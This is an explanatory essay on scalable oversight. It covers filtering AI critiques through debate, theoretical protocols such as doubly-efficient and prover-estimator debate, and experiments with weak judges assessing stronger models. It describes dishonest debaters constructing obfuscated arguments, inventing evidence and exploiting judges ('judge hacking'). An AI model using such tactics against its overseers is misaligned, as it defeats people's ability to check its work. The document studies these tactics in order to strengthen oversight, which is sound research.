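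In the same data, whether an AI reviewer's criticism matched one made by a human was barely better than chance at distinguishing correct criticisms from incorrect ones. About 74% of the AI reviewers' criticisms had a match, and 84% of those were correct, compared with 82% of the unmatched ones. So about 75% of the correct criticisms had a match, as did about 71% of the incorrect ones.

**Acceptance** by the author or maintainer has the advantage that these people know the work. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) uses developers' responses on GitHub because a review comment has no test to pass, and because a company would have to change the behaviour of many real developers to manipulate the result. However, more than half of the code changes that a bot reviewed had no human activity afterwards, and this lack of response can't be counted as rejection.

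Developers also reject comments for reasons unrelated to truth. In a study by Lin and colleagues that Pan and colleagues cite, developers rejected 56.3% of the reviews by CodeRabbit, an AI code reviewer. Some were false alarms, but others were redundant, out of scope or at odds with what the developer intended. Similarly, curl's team declined to call 36 real bugs vulnerabilities. An author may also accept an invalid comment to get the work approved.

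### Known answers and FindTheFlaws

Known answers have a different weakness, because they show whether the work is correct, not whether the critique is. If a solution's final answer differs from the recorded one, the verdict "this is wrong" is correct whatever reason the critic gives. The mistaken complaint about rounding in the averaging function would count as a success. A solution can also reach the right answer through a faulty step, and a valid critique of that step would then count as a mistake. Judges, too, can reach correct verdicts for poor reasons. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) records a judge that did so by relying on what the debaters had written instead of checking it.

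According to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), experiments on debate and related methods have mostly measured whether the judge reaches the right verdict, with far less attention to whether the judge finds the actual error. One reason is that labelling errors in long arguments is expensive. *FindTheFlaws* supplies such labels in five datasets. Four contain solutions to medical exam questions, science questions, mathematics problems and Python exercises. The fifth contains experts' sentence-by-sentence annotations of answers about surgery, American law and the constructed language Lojban. Models made some of the errors unprompted and inserted others on request, and experts wrote the rest.

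The datasets test separately whether a model can tell a correct solution from a flawed one and whether it can name the same error as the expert. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at the first task but worse at the second. The best model named the expert's error in 69% of the flawed solutions. Even when Recchia and colleagues showed o3 the correct solution next to the flawed one, its description of the first error matched the expert's only 79% of the time. Some of the best model's misses may therefore come from the labels or the matching.

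The Python dataset comes closest to a test for a critique filter, because it contains arguments about whether a program is correct, with expert explanations of what is wrong with the arguments. About 300 of these arguments reach the right verdict on the program for a wrong reason. The best model identified the problem with the argument in 40% of these cases, compared with 26% for the human expert baseline. The experts' low score suggests that people describe the same problem differently, but both models and experts also frequently missed subtle errors in arguments whose conclusion was right. In an adversarial exchange, an invalid critique may therefore be especially hard to refute when the work contains some other fault.

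With these labels, an experimenter can run an exchange over critiques of the solutions and count a critique as valid only if it names the annotated error. This measures $a$ and $b$ for the reasons instead of the verdicts. If accuracy falls on harder questions, the labels can also help show whether the debaters are making more false arguments or the judge is only worse at following true ones. But the science and mathematics tasks ask only for the first error, so a valid critique of a later one would count as invalid. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes that finding the first error is hard even for strong checking models. Recchia and colleagues also used a Claude model to decide whether two descriptions matched, which may favour certain styles of explanation.

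After an experiment has ended, researchers can also examine the reasons given in the reviews. Shen and colleagues examined the 205 reviews that had rejected a wrong patch, and most named the defect that the failing test checks for. But models wrote the reference descriptions of the defects and compared the reviews with them, and no person validated the result.

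## Why should a valid critique be easier to defend than an invalid one?

Irving and colleagues claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which is a theoretical reason to expect valid critiques to survive more often than invalid ones.

### The argument from optimal play

Suppose the judge can always tell whether the last statement in an exchange is true. A debater who ends on a false statement then loses. One turn earlier, the opponent can win by exposing a false statement in terms the judge can check, but has no such reply to a true one. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn. So if both sides play as well as possible, the side that is right about the critique wins.

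A critique might claim that the averaging function crashes on an empty list. If the critique is valid, the advocate can point to a call that can pass the function an empty list. If it is invalid, the challenger can point to the check that protects whichever call the advocate names.

In an exchange of three statements, the advocate can force a win if

$$\exists s_1\ \forall s_2\ \exists s_3:\ J(s_1, s_2, s_3) = 1$$

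This means the advocate has an opening statement $s_1$ such that, whatever the challenger answers ($s_2$), some reply $s_3$ makes the judge $J$ accept the critique. Longer exchanges let the judge settle harder questions. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited time can settle any problem in the class PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation would take astronomically long.

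The argument rests on five assumptions:

1. Each side tries to win.
2. One of the sides is right.
3. The side that is right can find the winning statements.
4. Debaters cannot change the meaning of their statements afterwards.
5. The judge can check the last step and decides by it.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, warn that it may be unrealistic to expect two models to have the right incentives and equal abilities, with one of them truthful. Filtering critiques has an advantage here over debating two answers, which may both be wrong. A precise critique is either valid or invalid, so either the advocate or the challenger is right. But a model on the right side may still argue dishonestly. For example, a challenger could defeat an invalid critique by inventing a check that the code does not contain, and the same tactic would work against a valid one.

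Whether each side tries to win depends on how developers set up the exchange. Models that are only told to object may give in too easily, and models trained to win may learn judge hacking, which means exploiting the judge's weaknesses. The scoring can also reward the wrong behaviour. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano gave the example of a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They therefore used a scoring rule that penalises confident errors heavily, so that the honest debater does better on average.

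They also tested debate on physics problems, with people as debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, or used an ambiguous term and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To counter this in AI debaters, Barnes and Christiano propose cross-examination, in which the system saves a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it cannot adapt its answer. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could stand in for the copy. Crowd workers judged poorly, apparently in part because they were inattentive, so Barnes and Christiano accepted only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly. They also required at least one mistake on an easy physics quiz, so that the debated problems would still be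 hard for the judges.

The assumption about ability is the hardest to satisfy. The side that is right may not think of the winning statement, or finding it may take more computing power than anyone has.

### Survival in Dung's theory of argumentation

A theory that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995 shows what happens when nobody thinks of an argument. Dung ignored the content of arguments and recorded only which argument attacks which. An argument stands if it has no attackers or if all its attackers are defeated, and it is defeated if a standing argument attacks it. One applies these rules until nothing changes. So a critique survives if standing arguments defeat every attack on it.

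The dispute about the averaging function has four arguments, and each arrow is an attack:

$$\text{reply} \rightarrow \text{rebuttal} \rightarrow \text{critique} \rightarrow \text{work}$$

| Argument | Content | With the reply | Without the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | The program handles every list correctly | Defeated | Stands |
| Critique | It crashes on an empty list | Stands | Defeated |
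| Rebuttal | It checks the list before calling the function | Defeated | Stands |
| Reply | The monthly report calls the function without a check | Stands | Nobody makes it |

If the advocate overlooks the monthly report, the rebuttal defeats the critique even though the program still crashes. An invalid critique can likewise survive because the challenger overlooks a rebuttal. Survival therefore depends on which arguments the two sides have produced. The argument from optimal play avoids this problem by assuming that the correct side always finds its best reply, but a real model may not find it in a few rounds.

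In a simple chain like this one, every new argument reverses the verdict on the critique. A judge who accepted every attack would always favour whoever spoke last, so the judge has to decide whether each attack succeeds. Dung's theory assumes this has already been decided. If two arguments attack each other and no other argument attacks either, neither stands under the rules above, so the burden of proof has to settle the dispute.

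### Witnesses and critique-resilient answers

A judge can assess an attack more easily if it comes with a witness. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, require one for every critique. They want to compare models on mathematics questions for which people can no longer write reliable answer keys. Their method suits fields where wrong answers have witnesses that someone can check by reading only an excerpt, such as a counterexample to one step of a proof. A critique of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ is valid, by their definition, if

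$$\text{Check}_V(w;\, q, a, B) = \text{UPHELD}$$

where $w$ is the witness, $V$ is the verifier and $B$ is the verifier's budget of time and effort. A critique of a real fault is thus invalid in this sense if the verifier can't confirm it within the budget. Marro and colleagues also require that the verifier never upholds a false witness. If that holds, every critique it upholds describes a real fault.

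One reason a valid critique should be easier to defend is that its advocate can end the dispute by producing a witness, an excerpt that shows the fault. An invalid critique has no genuine witness. The challenger has no equivalent, because no single excerpt can show that a long proof is free of faults.

Critics can make three types of claim:

- **Incorrectness:** the answer contains a specific error, and the witness may be a counterexample or a contradiction.
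- **Ill-posedness:** the question itself is faulty, for example because two readings of it lead to different answers.
- **Obscurity:** the answer leaves out so much that nobody can check it within the budget. Here the witness is the gap, such as a major claim without a justification.

In the first stage of the procedure, a model writes a question and answers it. All the other models may criticise the question and the answer. A single upheld critique removes the question, so a model cannot win by asking impossible ones. In the second stage, another model answers the question, and the first model either accepts this answer or criticises it. If it criticises the answer, it becomes the advocate of the critique and the answering model becomes the challenger.

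The two sides can each make up to five statements, and either can concede early. The six models not involved then vote. Marro and colleagues accept a unanimous verdict and send every other case to people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science. These human judges spent roughly half an hour per claim, or about 90 hours on 186 claims, including some from preliminary experiments. Judges must reject a critique that names the wrong fault, even if the answer is wrong for another reason. But a critique with several complaints passes if one of them identifies a material error, so false complaints can survive alongside a true one.

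The experiment used eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and 44 areas of mathematics. Of 2,464 pairings of a question with an answering model, 1,897 passed the first stage, and the model answered in 1,819 of these. The questions' authors accepted 1,201 answers and criticised 618. The model judges upheld 566 of the critiques and rejected 10, and people decided 44. These figures add up to 620 rather than 618, so at least one published count is slightly off. The final totals of wins and losses imply that about 593 of the 618 critiques survived and about 4% were rejected.

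The rate may be this low because the critics checked their work before submitting it and so rarely made invalid critiques, or because the judges agreed too readily. Marro and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a stand-in for truth and found that it agreed with 88 to 96% of the critics' assessments, depending on the critic, but GPT-5.4 may share errors with the judges. The resulting ranking of the models also correlated with their ranking in three mathematics competitions (Spearman correlations of 0.82 to 0.85). This suggests that the verdicts are right often enough to rank models, which is a weaker requirement than being right about each critique.

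Marro and colleagues call an answer critique-resilient, and treat it as correct, if no critique of incorrectness or obscurity was upheld against it. If the verifier is sound, a confirmed error proves the answer wrong. If no error is confirmed, we know only that these critics found none that this verifier could confirm within its budget. The answer may have survived because the question was easy or because the critic missed an error, and survival doesn't distinguish between the two.

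To see how often errors escape, Marro and colleagues paired answers to the same question, using only answers that nobody had proved wrong. GPT-5.4 judged that the two answers contradicted each other in 160 of 3,779 pairs, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The share of contradictory pairs was 14 to 18% when one answer came from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% when both came from the strongest models. They suggest that the method misses fewer errors as models improve. But the comparison would miss any error that both models make, because their answers would not contradict each other.

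### Obfuscated arguments

Evidence of a flaw helps only if a debater can find it. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can locate the flaw. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, a fast test shows that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor up to some value $X$ and none between $X$ and its square root. At least one of these statements must be false, since every non-prime number has a factor no larger than its square root. The honest debater knows this but cannot tell which statement to attack. If the honest debater picks one anyway, the opponent splits that range in two, and the honest debater again cannot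 tell which half to attack.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors. They worry more about dishonest arguments that look honest, and give a general recipe for constructing them. To defend a false statement $F$, the dishonest debater chooses a statement $A$ that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims both "$A$" and "if $A$, then $F$". If $A$ is false, the first claim is false, while the second counts as true in formal logic because its condition is not met. If $A$ is true, only the second claim is false. The debater can defend each claim in a similar way with two more, and exactly one claim at the lowest level will always be false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, so a judge who checks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

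An honest argument can also have 1,024 steps, all of them correct, while a dishonest opponent insists that one of them must be wrong. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, a debater who defends it and another who says it has a flaw but can't say where. If the judge ignores such objections, the false argument wins, but if the judge accepts them, the true argument loses.

This problem affects a critique filter in two ways. Faulty work can escape criticism altogether, because a critique has to name a specific fault. An advocate can also support an invalid critique with an obfuscated argument that the challenger cannot refute. The obscurity claims of Marro and colleagues offer some protection, because an answer can lose solely for being too long to check, but a correct answer can lose this way too.

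The evidence from the physics debates consists of worked examples, and Barnes and Christiano do not report how often experts fail to find the flaws. The honest arguments were also unwieldy. Two had about 30 statements each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single statement to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. Such an argument must be short, or robust enough that its conclusion would be false only if it had many flaws.

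### Doubly-efficient debate

One reply is doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023. In its simplest form, one debater must write out every step of the argument so that a person could judge each one, the opponent names a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

Obfuscation fails here because the honest side can check every step. For an argument of $T$ steps, the honest side needs computing time on the order of $T \log T$, little more than the argument itself takes. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The honest side wins even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

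People often disagree about a step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a version that uses probabilities. In their example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study, estimating a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the opponent objects, human raters examine the study, and the first model wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

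This version works well only if small changes in individual judgements do not add up to a large change in the result. Specifically, if no judgement's probability changes by more than $\delta$, the probability of the final result must change by at most $K\delta$. The number of judgements the judge needs grows with $K^2$. Even for $K = 1$, the published protocol, taken literally, would require about 20 million samples of human judgement on the disputed step. Proofs of this kind are rarely optimised for small constants, but this figure shows that a constant number of judgements can still be large.

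Doubly-efficient debate also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and that these judgements are right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge errs on some questions. The most restrictive assumption is that someone can write out the complete argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation that is short for an AI system can be infeasibly long in a form that people can judge. Debaters could then explore only part of the argument, which would make obfuscation possible again.

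### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the debaters explore only part of an argument but no longer require the critic to find the flaw. This is a proposer-critic debate, in which the prover proposes an answer and the estimator assesses it:

1. The prover claims an answer, and the estimator gives a probability that it is right.
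2. The prover divides the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
5. The two sides divide this subclaim in the same way, and continue until a person can judge what is left.

Each time a claim is divided into subclaims, the protocol compares the estimator's probability for the claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the subclaims. The prover gains points if the first probability was wrong in the direction the prover predicted, and loses points if it was wrong in the other. In the last round, the protocol compares the estimator's probability with a human judgement. More points are at stake each round, so a prover who has answered honestly throughout can make up for earlier losses.

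Suppose the prover claims that a number is prime and splits this into ten subclaims, one for each of ten ranges of possible factors, that the range contains no factor. One range does contain a factor, but neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, it will gain 0.1 points nine times in ten and lose 0.9 points one time in ten, for an average of zero (leaving aside the rising stakes). Obfuscation no longer helps the prover, because to gain on average it would have to know where the estimator is wrong.

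But this can also defeat a correct argument. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, all of them true. The estimator can assign probabilities under which exactly one step is false and each step has a 1% chance of being that step. The conclusion is then certainly false under these probabilities, but each step's probability of being true is only one percentage point too low, so an honest prover gains very little by challenging any one step.

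The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires stability. If each subclaim's answer changes with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, a $\rho$-stable argument satisfies

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\varepsilon$$

For the 100-step proof, $\rho$ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make an error in the conclusion certain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this kind of argument with the claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of the studies support it, a quarter of those supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4.

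If the argument is stable and an honest prover can answer every subclaim, the prover is guaranteed a minimum average reward whatever the estimator does. If the prover is dishonest, some estimator with comparable computing power can keep the prover's average reward low, even if the argument is unstable. The protocol therefore errs by rejecting correct arguments. In a critique filter where the advocate is the prover, instability would cause more valid critiques to be rejected but would not cause more invalid ones to survive.

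Stability also determines how many debates are needed. With $d$ rounds, developers need roughly $\rho^d$ debates before the rewards become informative, which is about 1,000 for five rounds and $\rho = 4$. If every claim depends on all of its ten subclaims, $\rho$ is 10 and the number rises to 100,000. That is also the number of statements at the lowest level, so the method is then no more efficient than checking everything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical claims could instead go to software that checks formal proofs.

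Their theorem shows that a good enough estimator exists, but their procedure for constructing it requires the true answers, so in practice training would have to find one another way. The guarantee also concerns average rewards, so individual debates can still end in a wrong verdict. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who are now co-authors of the paper found and corrected the error.

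An estimator who gives each of ten subclaims a 10% chance of being false has good reason to distrust the work, but has not given its author a critique they could act on. This is a further difficulty for a critique filter, though the filter could still use the protocol by making the advocate prove the claim "this critique is valid".

A judge may not need an opponent if the argument is robust enough. Chen and colleagues study arguments whose conclusion stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements in them change. Suppose an argument uses 10,000 judgements and its conclusion can change only if more than 1% of them do. A dishonest prover would have to misreport over 100 judgements to change the conclusion, and a judge who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The full protocols also verify that the prover asked the right questions. Chen and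 colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every argument, because the judge must check every judgement when the conclusion depends on all of them. An opponent who can point to the one false step saves the judge the most work on these arguments, but they also give a dishonest debater the best chance of hiding that step.

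## When does an objection help a judge that is weaker than the models arguing?

The theoretical case for debate depends on the judge being able to check the last step of an exchange. In practice, the judge is often a cheaper or less capable model than the ones arguing. An objection helps such a judge only if it leads to better verdicts than the judge would reach alone. Experiments have found gains in some settings and none in others.

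### Judges who cannot see the source

In one early experiment, the judge was weaker only because it had not read the story being discussed. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories, each with one correct and one wrong answer. Two models that had read the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a software tool marked which of their quotations appeared in it. The judge saw only the arguments. For comparison, the researchers ran consultancy, in which a single model defends an answer and nobody objects. They assigned the consultant the correct answer in half of the cases.

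Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% after a debate. Model judges were right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time in the same conditions. They did worse with a consultant than after a debate partly because the judge was gullible. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Since the consultant was wrong in half of the cases, such a judge can be right at most 60% of the time. The talk also reports that debate still did well in follow-up work with a better-calibrated judge.

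The quotation tool also mattered because without it, Khan and colleagues note, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right.

The judge in a critique filter can often read the code or the paper itself, so it doesn't depend on the debaters for quotations. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested this situation in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using questions on mathematics, logic and science for which the judge had everything the debaters had. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debate still beat consultancy, but was hardly better than letting the judge answer alone. Among the judges, GPT-3.5 gained from debate, while Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant gain. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

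Kenton and colleagues also looked separately at cases in which a model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. When that answer was wrong, the judge noticed much more often if a second model argued against it. When the answer was right, the judge did somewhat worse with the second model than with a consultant alone. The second model had to argue against the answer even when it was right.

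### A critic that may agree

Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal dropped this requirement in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026). In their version of proposer-critic debate, a proposer solves a problem, and a critic reads the solution and says whether it agrees and why. Both then speak in two further rounds, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the problem and the full solution throughout. In the consultancy baseline, the same proposer defends its solution without a critic.

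The critique here is the claim that the solution is wrong. A critic that objects is the critique's advocate, and the proposer is its challenger. If the critic agrees with the solution, there is no critique.

The researchers used 976 programming-contest problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. In each puzzle, the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid, and only an exact match counts. The judges were often much weaker than the debaters. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles on its own, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

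Elasky and colleagues measure the judge with macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores:

$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{F_1^{\text{correct}} + F_1^{\text{wrong}}}{2}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For the label "wrong", $P$ is the share of solutions with that label that are wrong, and $R$ is the share of wrong solutions that receive the label. Both are defined the same way for "correct". If 60.8% of the solutions are correct and a judge accepts every solution, its accuracy is 60.8%, but its F1 for wrong solutions is zero and its macro-F1 is only 0.378. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because a judge who hears only the proposer tends to agree too readily.

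They published the scores in a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). The table lists the debaters' model first, then the judge. A label such as 122B gives a model's size in billions of parameters. Small mismatches between the columns come from rounding.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
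| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant. The last two differences are not, although the experiment could easily have missed a gain of less than three to five points in those cases. Where debate helped, it was mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. Gemini 3 Flash accepted a wrong solution to 18.3% of the puzzles with consultancy and 8.3% with debate. The figure fell from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus 4.5 and from 16.0% to 8.7% for the larger Qwen judge. None of the three judges rejected more correct solutions with debate than with consultancy.

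Julian Michael, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected in a comment on the post that macro-F1 favours judges that divide their verdicts more evenly, so debate might look better merely because it makes the judge accept solutions less often. Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating what a judge guessing at random would score if it accepted as many solutions as the real one did. For the larger Qwen pairing, this explained about one point of the 14-point gain in macro-F1. Plain accuracy also rose in all three pairings, by 7.6 to 10.9 points, so the improvement is real, though it looks larger in macro-F1 than in accuracy.

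### A critic that is better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues explain the difference between the pairings with two conditions. The first is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The table compares macro-F1 for the judge when it sees only the solution, for the critic's own verdicts, and for the judge after it reads the critic's first statement. The critic's scores are calculated from the published counts of its right and wrong verdicts.

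| Debaters / judge | Judge alone | Critic | Judge after critic's first statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

In the three pairings that gained, the critic was 12 to 20 points better than the judge alone. The smaller Qwen critic was no better than its judge. Elasky and colleagues describe the gpt-oss critic as slightly worse than its judge, but by their counts it was about six points worse.

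A model's objections may not help a weaker judge even if the model is better at checking solutions than at finding them. In all five pairings, the debaters solved 60 to 74% of the problems, but as critics they classified 76 to 91% of the solutions correctly.

The table also shows that judges that improved ended up only about as good as the critic. The larger Qwen critic objected to correct solutions on 3.5% of the problems, and after the full debate its judge rejected correct solutions on 3.4%. The result would have been much the same if the critic had labelled the solutions itself. So this experiment is good evidence that a weak judge can use a stronger critic's knowledge, but much weaker evidence that the judge can tell the critic's valid objections from its invalid ones, which is what a filter has to do.

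The Opus pairing gained in a different way from the others. On its own, Opus 4.5 rejected many correct solutions that it could not have found. After reading the critic's first statement, it accepted 33 percentage points more of the correct solutions and 8.5 points more of the wrong ones. This judge therefore benefited more from the critic's agreement than from its objections, and would have lost that benefit if the critic had always been required to object.

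Better evidence for the first condition comes from a follow-up on the larger Qwen pairing, in which the researchers kept the debates and changed only the judge or its instructions:

| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
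| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 |

When the judge was the 122B model, it was as capable as the critic, and most of the gain disappeared. The last gain in the table is no longer statistically significant. The debate score hardly changed across the four rows, while the consultancy score rose by almost 13 points. The measured benefit of an objection therefore depended mostly on how badly the judge did without one. An experimenter who picks a weak judge, or gives it unsuitable instructions, will find a large benefit.

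The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example itself. Removing them helped the smaller Qwen judge when it was given only the proposer's argument, but the gpt-oss judge did worse without them in every format, partly because the software could not read as many of its verdicts. The researchers treat 7.3 points as the safer estimate for the larger Qwen pairing. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with simpler instructions, so the gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points may also depend on the wording.

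### Checking and summarising

The second condition is that the judge must check the objection. Elasky and colleagues found that some judges only summarised what the critic had said, as if it were witness testimony.

In one success, a program was supposed to build a tree (connected points that branch) so that the sizes of all its branches add up to a given total. The program rejected totals smaller than the number of points, but the smallest possible total is almost twice that number. When the judge saw only the program, it repeated the examples from the problem statement and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked out that a tree with three points has a total of at least 5. It then traced how the program handles a total of 3, a test neither debater had run, and correctly rejected the program.

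The gpt-oss judge missed an error that was easier to check. The critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong output for the input 0. The judge drew up a table of test cases in which the program had a special rule for 0 and printed the right answer. The program has no such rule, but the judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

To see how common this was, the researchers had Claude Opus read the judges' written verdicts and record whether each judge had done a check of its own. These are the rates for verdicts that were correct:

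| Judge | Solution only | With critic's first statement | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 100% | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 16% | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 25% | 67% | 53% |

A critic's presence made the two judges that gained nothing check less often. gpt-oss-20B checked 67% of the time when it had only the solution, and 16% of the time when it could read the critic's opinion. An objection can therefore replace the judge's own checking instead of guiding it.

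The table probably overstates how much the other three judges relied on their own checks. No person verified the labels, and a judge can write out a check that has no influence on its verdict. The later post gives some reason to suspect that this happens. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (here presumably the share of solutions it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Problems that mislead a critic are probably harder, which would lower the second figure anyway. Elasky and colleagues still conclude that the judge's behaviour is "likely just rubber stamping", although they had instructed it to verify the solution for itself.

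Checking can also go wrong. In one debate, the proposer and the critic both correctly said that a program worked. The judge, whose instructions required an independent test, said the program would overwrite the last item of a list, even though the line just above the one it objected to prevents this. When judges accepted wrong solutions to the puzzles, it was mostly because they checked that the grid followed the proposer's rule but not that the rule fitted the examples. According to Claude Opus, this happened in at least 89% of such errors.

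We can't tell from this study which of the two conditions matters more, because both hold in three pairings and both fail in the other two. The pairings that gained also had the more capable models, and with only five pairings, many other differences could explain the pattern. In every pairing, the judge and the critic came from the same developer, so they may have shared errors that a different judge would have noticed.

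### How often an objection hit a wrong solution

The counts of the critic's verdicts allow two further calculations. One gives the share of its objections that were aimed at a wrong solution, and the other the share of wrong solutions that drew an objection:

| Critic | Objections aimed at a wrong solution | Wrong solutions that drew an objection | Wrong solutions among all solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
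| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 49% | 39% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 85% | 73% | 26% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83% | 47% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 67% | 63% | 35% |

Of Gemini's 36 objections, 35 (97%) were aimed at wrong solutions. For the smaller Qwen critic, the share was two thirds, which was still informative because only 35% of all its programs were wrong. Opus and gpt-oss objected less often and missed about half of the wrong solutions.

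How much objections help a judge depends on how often they are right and on what they add to the judge's own assessment. The gpt-oss critic's objections were nearly as reliable as those of the larger Qwen critic, but its judge gained nothing from them. That judge already did well alone, and its critic missed more than half of the wrong solutions.

The researchers counted an objection as correct whenever the solution was wrong, whatever reason the critic gave, so the percentages in the first column are upper limits on the share of valid objections. For example, the critic was right that the program fails on the input 0, but it said the program prints 0 when it actually prints 4.

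Between 65 and 85% of objections to correct programs contained a faulty trace, meaning an incorrect step-by-step account of what the program does. In one case, a critic traced a correct program but left out the line that lowers a counter, and concluded that the program would return −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace. Critics objected to correct solutions much less often on the puzzles, on less than 2% of the problems. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false rule is hard to make plausible when several examples contradict it, whereas a false trace can easily convince a judge that doesn't run the program.

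One critic made a similar error on a puzzle. It worked out the correct grid, which was identical to the proposer's, but misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7. It kept its objection even after the proposer quoted the row again. In both cases the challenger had a decisive answer that anyone could check, and the advocate did not concede. A filter that drops a critique only when its advocate concedes would have kept both.

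### Replies and a second consultant

Elasky and colleagues found that the judge did no better after the replies than after the critic's first statement alone. If exchanges work by exposing claims to a reply, the replies should have helped. In the three pairings that gained from debate, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the replies on 94 to 99% of the problems, and macro-F1 did not differ significantly. For the Gemini pairing, a full debate cost an estimated 49 cents per puzzle, compared with 13 cents for one statement by the critic and a verdict.

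The replies made the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, more lenient but no better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. They changed 104 of its verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection. It wrongly rejected a correct program on 7.5% of problems, down from 11.4%, but accepted an incorrect one on 14.9%, up from 11.1%.

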